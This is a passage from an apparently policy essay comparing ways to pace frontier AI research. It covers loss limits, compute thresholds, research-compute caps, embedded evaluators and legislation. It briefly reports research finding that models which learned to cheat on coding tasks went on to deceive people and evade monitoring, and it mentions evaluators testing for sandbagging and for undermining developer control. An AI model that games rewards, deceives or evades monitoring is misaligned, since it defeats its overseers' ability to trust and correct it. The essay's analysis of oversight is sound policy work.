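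Another weakness is that loss isn't tied to test results that anyone can act on. Developers can forecast a model's loss quite well before training it, but they can't tell from a forecast of 0.70 whether the model will be able to run a research project. Karnofsky's conditional rule names a dangerous ability and then works back to a test for it. A loss limit doesn't specify an ability, which is an advantage if the most dangerous abilities are ones nobody has thought of, but it makes it hard to explain to a government why the limit is 0.70 and not 0.65.

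The lowest achievable loss is also unknown. No model can predict text perfectly, because a programmer may reasonably call a variable "total" or "sum". If the lowest achievable loss is 0.60, going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.69 uses up about 70% of the possible improvement. If it is 0.30, the same step uses up only about 35%, so most of the possible improvement would lie beyond a limit of 0.69. The remaining weakness is that loss does not measure progress made after pretraining, which was the main point of Anthropic's reply.

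### The same loss, different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He wrote that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it has three drawbacks as a limit.

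The most important problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Anthropic compared the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on its capability index. The last column below applies an invented limit of 0.90 to those losses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Allowed under a limit of 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
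| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points in capability but only 0.002 in loss. At the pace that METR's analysis implies for Anthropic before its recent acceleration, 22 points is nearly a year and a half of progress. The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is 12 points more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

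These examples come from a period that suits Kaplan's argument. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress over that period came from later stages of training. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2. A loss limit set in early 2024 would therefore have missed the arrival of reasoning models, but one set at the start of 2026 could have held OpenAI back considerably.

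The loss limit could also lead companies to shift their effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for getting results, including by means its developers didn't intend. In research published in November 2025, Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, even in situations unrelated to their training. A company that reached the loss limit and then doubled its reinforcement learning might end up with a less trustworthy model than if there had been no limit.

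Kaplan also objects that a company can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Outsiders can't rank OpenAI and Anthropic by their published loss curves either. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Anthropic would rather combine several measures, covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It plans to share data with OpenAI and other companies. Its position is closer to Pachocki's than headlines suggested, because he had already asked for limits based on perplexity and other measurements. But in the autumn, Anthropic and METR could not pin down how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's combined measures cover more of the danger than a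 loss limit does, but they also bring back the arguments that a loss limit was supposed to avoid.

### Gaming the number and storing up progress

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

A company under such a limit has an incentive to make its loss look high while keeping its model capable. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z because it assigns zero probability to every token containing one. The first Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that at once, but a subtler trick might work. If a model assigned a probability of one in a billion to one token in every thousand that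 it could have predicted easily, its loss would rise by about 0.02, compared with a difference of 0.028 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

To catch this, auditors would have to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, nobody could say in some cases whether the company was cheating. For example, a developer might start training its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps in the middle of a text. Either change could be a sincere research decision and still make the standard test a poor measure of the model. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives, and Larsen and colleagues consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

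A deeper problem is that a company barred from training a better model can still look for better ways to train one. AI policy writers call the resulting stock of unused improvements an overhang. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), a study led by Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so the same compute goes about 2.8 times as far each year. If a limit lasted two years and research continued at that rate, the first model trained afterwards would perform as if it had nearly eight times as much compute (2.8 × 2.8). Two years of delayed progress could arrive within one training run, and safety reviews and governments handle that kind of sudden change worst. A rival could also steal the improvements in the meantime, or a company could break the agreement and catch up very quickly.

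Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem. If companies move computing power from research to other uses, they can move it back. If they delay using a new model, its abilities are available as soon as the delay ends. Somewhat less unused progress would build up under Pachocki's limit than under a cap on all capabilities, because companies could keep using what they learn about reinforcement learning.

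They still favour the limit, because a later burst would be worse than having no limit only if its harm outweighed the value of the extra time. The burst might never happen, since governments and companies could keep the limit or raise it gradually. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and amend the standard, and they expect other limits to be easier to add once companies have accepted one real limit. Their condition is that a reasonable third party must decide whether a company has complied. Pachocki's article doesn't identify one.

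This case for the limit depends on how the two extra years are used. They would help if they produced the better monitoring that Pachocki wants, but would do little good if companies spent them on reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think further training could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a loss limit adopted today might not stop AI from automating AI research. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused improvements.

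### A line at 10^26 operations

Training compute is a less direct measure of a model's abilities than loss, but it is easier to count. Pretraining a typical language model takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (learned number) the model uses. A model that uses 400 billion parameters and is trained on 40 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion operations, or 9.6 × 10^25, which is just under the common threshold of 10^26. Training it on another two trillion tokens would put it over the threshold but hardly change what it could do.

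An inspector can get roughly the same answer from the hardware. If 25,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they take 116 days to perform 10^26 operations. Large numbers of chips are expensive and draw a lot of electricity, so a government can look for big training runs without reading any company's code. Several plans for international agreements rely on compute for this reason.

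California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the compute threshold to decide which developers must be open about safety. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers that pass the threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. Developers that pass only the compute threshold have lighter duties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded the threshold at the time, and that other major companies would probably cross it soon. It also noted that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that some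 powerful models might not be covered.

Kaplan's article reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations, and often considerably less. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026). A model can therefore be among the best in the world and still fall below a compute threshold that legislators set to identify the most powerful models.

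Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same discussion that the revelation covers only "most" of Anthropic's models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26. A company with one model over the threshold may have some duties because of it. But the models below the threshold are not minor products, and whether a company crosses it depends on which size of model the company happens to release, which makes the threshold a weak guide to danger.

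Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency improves 2.8 times a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take less than 10^25 in about two and a quarter years. Legislators would have to lower a compute threshold every year to cover the same abilities, and each reduction would also bring in smaller developers and universities, unless a revenue test like California's excluded them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, foresaw that laws which assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs would lose their force when companies turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A loss threshold has an advantage over a compute threshold, because loss falls when a company finds a better way to pretrain, even if the company uses no more compute.

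The low figures are a bigger problem for international agreements. backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, which would let companies publish improved algorithms because it assumes that inspectors would be monitoring every chip cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less than 10^26 operations, inspectors would also have to find smaller clusters, which are much more numerous. Another participant concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

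Nesov was less pessimistic because the outcome depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He supposed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that training has since become about three times as efficient. Reproducing it would now take 10^26 operations, and matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more. These figures are guesses, but even on his view, a government would have only a few years before the required cluster became much smaller.

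The flaws of a compute threshold are tolerable in a law like California's SB 53, which uses compute to decide which companies must report, because legislators can add other criteria and a missed model can be caught later. They are much more serious in a red line. A cap of 10^26 operations on every training run would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in the year its progress roughly doubled in speed. The duties a threshold triggers also matter as much as the number. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's July incident.

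### Limiting the compute spent on improvement

A cap on training runs leaves a company free to run thousands of small experiments that make the next run better. Some researchers therefore want to limit the total computing power a company uses to improve its models. That would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use, so the company would have fewer unused improvements to apply if the limit were lifted. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives a 10% cap on compute for AI research as an example.

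Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 to improve its models, 30,000 to serve customers and 10,000 for safety work. If at most 10% of its chips could go to improvement, it could use only 10,000 for that purpose, a sixth as many. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally, as Cotra assumes, research output would fall to about 41% of its old level (1 ÷ √6). The company could move the other 50,000 chips to customers and safety. But the cap would not hold research down permanently, because a company that doubled its chips could also double the number it used for improvement.

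Such a cap requires a definition of improvement. Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer one in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* Their criteria are that restricting capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress, even when companies relabel their work to escape the limit, and that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

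Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three aims. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition because it would let companies use the rest of their compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They exclude outside use and some narrowly defined kinds of safety work and product development. If auditors found the boundaries too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would be willing to count the safety work, the product development or both.

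They argue that, in doubtful cases, it is much more acceptable to count an activity that does not speed up AI progress than to miss one that does. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. A researcher who thinks of a better algorithm on a walk has not broken the rule, but testing it in a large run would count against the limit.

Three hypothetical cases show why it is hard to separate capability research from other work. A company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the same training makes it better at following instructions in general. A team uses thousands of chips to make a model better at handling customers' accounts, and the model also gets better at planning. Researchers retrain a large model many times to find out where its deceptive behaviour comes from, and discover a way to train it faster. Each activity can honestly be described as safety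 work or product development, but each could also make the next model more capable. If false positives are preferable to missed cases, all three should probably count as capability research.

That makes the rule hard to evade, but it could also hold back safety research. Under the 10% cap in the example, every chip that auditors reclassify from safety to capabilities counts against the company's allowance, and the company will probably cut the safety project before it cuts its next model. Slowing down is meant to give safety researchers time, so a rule that made large safety experiments scarce would partly defeat the purpose. Westover and Sheffield's preference is still reasonable for work that looks like ordinary model training, but a separate allowance that outsiders approve in advance might do less damage for work such as the search for deceptive behaviour.

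It is also hard to separate serving customers from internal research. Lifland warns that a company could have its publicly available models do AI research and then bring the results back inside. It could also buy access to a competitor's model for its own research, and the competitor would record the chips as serving customers. Two companies could do this for each other. Auditors would therefore have to look at what large customers do with a model, which raises privacy problems.

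The auditors would also have to confirm that the company had no undisclosed chips. Lifland argues that almost any restriction on AI research needs this check, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on hidden hardware. This includes rules that make a company wait before using a new model internally. He wants companies to start by reporting how they divide their compute and letting third parties verify the reports. Anthropic included a snapshot of how it divides its own compute in the measurements it published in September.

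On December 7, the California legislator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit the proportion of compute that developers devote to AI research and require them to devote a minimum to safety and security. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill in *RTFB*, though he says he would have rejected one like it a year earlier for fear that the state would carry it out badly.

### How the three limits compare

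| Limit | Clarity | Ease of checking | Closeness to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | One number, once companies agree on a shared test text and unit | Moderate; an outsider can rerun the test, but must also look for deliberate sabotage | Moderate; it reflects better pretraining but not reinforcement learning |
| Training compute | One number, provided the rule specifies which stages of training count | Easiest, because large runs need many chips | Weakest; better algorithms produce the same abilities with less |
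| Compute spent on improvement | Poor at the edges, where safety, product and capability work overlap | Hardest; auditors must account for every chip and what it was doing | Closest; it restricts the research that AI is speeding up |

The limits that are easier to check are mostly less closely tied to the danger. A training-compute limit is the simplest to enforce, but Anthropic's figures suggest that it would now miss many of the models that matter. A limit on research compute addresses automated research most directly, because AI agents that do research need chips to run on and to experiment with. However, it also requires the most intrusive inspection and the most judgements about what counts toward it.

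Reporting loss is a reasonable compromise. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tested their models on the same secret texts, outsiders could see a jump in pretraining before any resulting products appeared. But loss would work poorly as the only limit, because companies already know how to make large capability gains without lowering it.

Unlike Anthropic's threshold or Pachocki's proposal, a cap on research compute can also work without a capability line. Lifland calls this unconditional pacing. The cap applies to every company from the day it starts, so nobody has to prove that a model has become dangerous. Someone would still have to decide when to relax it, based on what models can do and how well people can control them. Pachocki's limit has the same difficulty, since developers could disagree about whether a new monitoring method was good enough to count as his milestone. Zach Stein-Perlman,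 who prefers compute caps to loss limits, wrote in reply to Davidmanheim that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that he doesn't expect this to change soon.

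## Who decides that a line has been crossed, and what can outsiders check?

Someone has to decide when a company has reached a limit on AI research, whether the limit concerns what models can do, how fast they improve or how much compute the company uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide this for the lines they have drawn. In 2026 a few outsiders began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI with access to confidential data, but none can make a finding that binds the company.

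### Who makes the finding

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own senior staff, advises on whether a model has reached the High or Critical capability threshold. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides and may reject its advice. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes the finding as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A high test score is not decisive, so the decision usually depends on how the panel and the chief executive interpret mixed evidence.

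Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer decided together whether a line had been crossed. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the board's members. The current officer is Sam McCandlish, who replied to METR in November. The 2026 policy adds outside review of some Risk Reports, but METR's disagreement with the August report did not oblige Anthropic to change its finding.

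The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to internal councils, which review and approve the company's response when a model sets off an early warning. The company also says it aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public.

These arrangements have a practical advantage, since company staff see the evidence first and can act on it the same day. But the executives who decide are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with rivals, and in an unclear case they can choose the convenient reading without lying.

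Critics of OpenAI's Critical level say that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card for which OpenAI named no external evaluator. By their count, SecureBio and a US government centre tested the model's biology skills, while the same centre, the security company Irregular and Britain's AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, checked for deliberate underperformance, but OpenAI doesn't track that as a separate category. The criticism concerns one of only three tracked categories and a single model, and METR had tested the earlier GPT-5 on long software tasks. The gap still matters because self-improvement is the category in which a company can do the most without releasing anything.

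### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest any outsider has come to checking whether a red line on automated research has been crossed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

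METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had produced. It could catch a wrong interpretation of those scores but was less able to detect a badly run test. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, although METR's overall access exceeded its expectations.

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but under their agreement Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing information. It reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions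 were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

As a result, METR wrote, readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. When METR published its analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores, outsiders could redraw the chart, allow for a one-time jump and get a lower figure, but they cannot do the same with the evidence METR found more persuasive.

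METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February Risk Report had also relied on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

On November 27, the British MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head for the UK and Ireland replied a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to give the committee either the full report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess, and said that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, including that its models are probably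 improving at about twice their earlier rate. White did not say whether Anthropic still stands by its public finding in August that it had not reached a factor of two.

Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If the evidence shows which changes in training worked, publishing it would help competitors go faster, which people who worry about acceleration want to avoid. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any good evidence of acceleration, because records that show why a company sped up will usually also show how. It is also a weaker reason for withholding the evidence from a parliamentary committee than from the public, because a committee does not build AI models. White does not explain why the committee's members could not have read the material in confidence.

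Anthropic could answer that every extra reader is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reports two near-misses of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point it had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes neither group got anything sensitive.

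### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work on those terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

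Apollo Research gives the main argument for having outside evaluators work inside AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. By then the company might have been using it for months, and tests on the finished model could not have caught problems like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where a model is running, and testing the model alone cannot reveal them.

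The new terms on publication are better than those for the acceleration assessment. Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The size of the improvement depends on the full list of categories. In the same announcement, Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it cannot share with the public. If the categories cover both, the next report on acceleration could have the same gaps as the last one.

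Anthropic compares its plan to banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor has legal powers, while METR has only the powers Anthropic allows it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it is checking. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

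METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic partly answers this objection. In May it published a review saying that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion, and in November it publicly doubted Anthropic's finding about its own threshold. But although METR can embarrass Anthropic, it still has no authority over the company, which can end the arrangement.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Its other large partner, the consulting firm Accenture, will test that principle, because Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI and so has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the companies that supply it. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledged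 that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should be able to see or how they should report.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised access at "employee level" too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme that followed in November much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a limited task:

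- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test its monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

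None of these assessments measures how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research, so the gap that critics found in the GPT-5.5 system card remains.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research also limits what the evaluators can publish, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it some other way. If an engineer told an evaluator that agents now choose most of her team's experiments, for example, the evaluator would need supporting records or OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the evaluators may say so. Apollo Research's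 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the deal.

### What would an outsider need to see?

The evidence depends on the kind of line. The table's third column lists what a company could publish while telling competitors little about how it builds its models.

| Kind of line | Evidence needed to confirm it | Could publish at little cost | Needs confidential inspection |
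|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Every attempt, with the tools and time allowed, on a version of the model that does not refuse | Scores, margins of error, conditions | The tasks, which companies could otherwise train on |
| AI's share of the work | Agents' usage logs, code reviews, a sample of tasks that people have graded | Percentages, grading rules, error rates | The logs, which contain research ideas |
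| Replacement of staff | Results of a project that agents ran alone, and staffing by team | The outcome, and headcount by broad function | The content of the project |
| Speed of progress | Scores and dates for all models, including unreleased ones; growth in compute and staff | Scores, dates, growth rates | Training records, which show what produced each gain |
| Training loss | Results on a shared secret text, plus training code to rule out tricks | The loss figure | Code and data |
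| Compute | An inventory of chips and records of what each was doing | Totals, and shares by purpose | Records of individual jobs |

Companies have already published some of what they once treated as too sensitive. OpenAI and Anthropic both released loss curves in the autumn, and Anthropic also released a breakdown of its compute. A rival can learn from these figures how far ahead a company is, which has some commercial value, but not how to catch up. Training records and agents' logs are more sensitive because a competitor could copy methods from them.

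Outsiders need staffing and compute data because a company can speed up its research without help from AI. Suppose it has 1.5 times as many researchers as before and twice as much compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, as Cotra assumes, its research output would rise by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 1.5 × 2). An outsider who saw only the faster research might credit AI with the whole increase. The company could publish the two growth factors without revealing how many people or chips it has.

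Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that confidential checking is enough at this stage. Auditors need a settled method to audit against, and none exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims that an evaluator could mark true or false, and a good score on a test of model behaviour may only show that the model learned to pass that test in training. If the evidence stays hidden, other researchers cannot criticise the methods, so standards do not develop.

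Her argument is stronger for some lines than for others. An evaluator with access to usage logs could confirm in private that a company kept a new model away from a certain kind of work for two weeks, and most people would accept the answer. But competent people who see the same data disagree about whether progress has doubled, so one team's verdict cannot settle that question. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. METR had expertise and access, but nobody else can repeat its assessment.

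### The law requires disclosure, not a halt

California's SB 53 leaves large developers to define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. Doubling the speed of AI research does not meet that definition by itself. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state summaries of how they assess the risks of using models internally, which is the requirement most relevant to automated research, although it does not limit that research.

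California can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. A voluntary promise therefore has some legal force if it is in the document the law covers. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's requirement. Its pledge to halt development at the Critical level is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as covering practices that may go beyond the law. So the strictest consequence any of these companies has attached to automated research appears to lie outside the document that California can enforce. Making frameworks enforceable also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise that doesn't specify a measurement.

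The European Union's voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four kinds of systemic risk, including loss of control. They define their own risk tiers, report to the European Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. The Commission can fine companies for breaking the Act itself. Its officials can therefore demand more evidence than California's can, but they too would judge a company against tiers that the company wrote.

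New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's approach but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. At the federal level, companies including Anthropic have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. None of these measures specifies a level of automated AI research at which a company must stop. A new Californian bill, SB 27, would limit the compute that goes into AI research, but it has not become law.

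### Amodei's speed limit

On November 30, Amodei proposed moving part of the decision from companies to the state. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the plan an "early outline" of possible legislation. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release. Government or licensed private testers could block a release or an internal training run. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Capability thresholds would stop the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up.

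The wait is the most original part because it directly slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. Suppose a new model could help build its successor in four weeks, the pace in OpenAI's example for its Critical level. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch each generation to between 13 and 17 weeks, not far from the 20 weeks that the same example implies for 2024. The real effect would be smaller, since the previous model could keep working during the wait. Like a loss limit, the wait can be applied without settling how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

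Someone would still have to decide which models are "much more capable". A company could avoid ever having to wait by training a series of models that each improve on the last by slightly less than the law's limit. The rule also needs a definition of what counts as helping to build the next model. Amodei would let safety and security staff use a new model straight away, which brings back the problem of distinguishing safety research from capability research.

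Anthropic has voluntarily begun a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It calls the wait an experiment, and the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. However, a pause in releases does not stop a company from using its models for its own research.

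Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Anthropic offering to slow to 85 when it needs to stop. He makes what he considers a generous assumption, that the process will run for six generations of Claude once it takes off, which would make the total delay 12 weeks. The legal version would add 12 to 18 months, so his criticism applies much more strongly to what Anthropic is doing than to what Amodei wants Congress to require. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes powerful AI can be built safely.

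Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used that phrase to describe the November plan. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the rules. People who want more regulation share the worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first asked everyone to slow down. He does not think the industry should police itself.

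Regulatory capture usually takes the form of a rule so expensive that small firms can't comply, and a law limited to frontier companies largely avoids that. Whether the wait would protect Anthropic depends on how legislators define it. If a company must wait whenever its new model is much better than any other model, the rule holds back only the leader, and rivals catch up. If it must wait whenever the model is much better than its own previous one, followers wait too and the leader keeps its lead. The tighter export controls that Amodei wants alongside the law would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors under either definition. A law that required embedded evaluators would also create a market for firms such as Accenture. These effects are a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the definitions, though they don't make the proposals wrong.

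### Agreements between companies

Antitrust law is an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together without a new law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among rivals to hold back better products looks a lot like such an agreement, and good motives may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that agreed not to cross a common limit on training loss, as OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested, would be making a similar argument.

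Antitrust law still leaves AI companies some options. A company may slow down on its own, as Anthropic has with its 14 days. Competitors may lobby together for a law, since courts generally protect joint lobbying, and may then obey it together. They can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before they carry it out. Courts have been more tolerant of technical safety standards than of agreements to limit output.

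Antitrust law also affects who can judge a breach. If a panel of rival companies could order one of them to halt, that company could accuse the others of conspiring against it. The panel members would also have to see each other's training plans, and sharing such information can itself raise antitrust concerns. A government agency or an independent evaluator that receives each company's data separately would avoid most of these problems.

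### Checking between countries

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and he welcomes a hotline that the White House and China have agreed on for reporting incidents. The hotline helps when a government wants to share bad news, but neither side can use it to find out what the other has chosen not to report.

Checking whether a line has been crossed is harder between countries than within one. Anthropic was unwilling to show METR's full report to a committee of the British parliament, although Britain is a close ally of the United States and its AI Security Institute works with the company. Anthropic would be very unlikely to show the same evidence to Chinese inspectors, and Chinese companies would presumably be no more willing to open their records to Americans. Neither government would have much reason to trust an evaluator chosen by the other country's companies.

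Arms control offers a partial model. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, US inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Soviet town of Votkinsk. They could not go inside, but they could measure and X-ray what came out of the gate. This was enough to show that the factory was not producing the banned type, and it let the Soviets keep their manufacturing secrets. Automated AI research has no comparable point where inspectors could check what is being produced. Satellites can spot a large data centre, and inspectors can count its chips, but a chip running a research agent looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

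*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The snapshot would be saved in a form that an inspector could later compare with the developer's account of the training run, without the developer handing over the model or its data. This could reveal that a country had trained a large model in breach of a treaty, but not whether people or AI agents had designed it.

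## How can a red line be written so that it holds under uncertainty?

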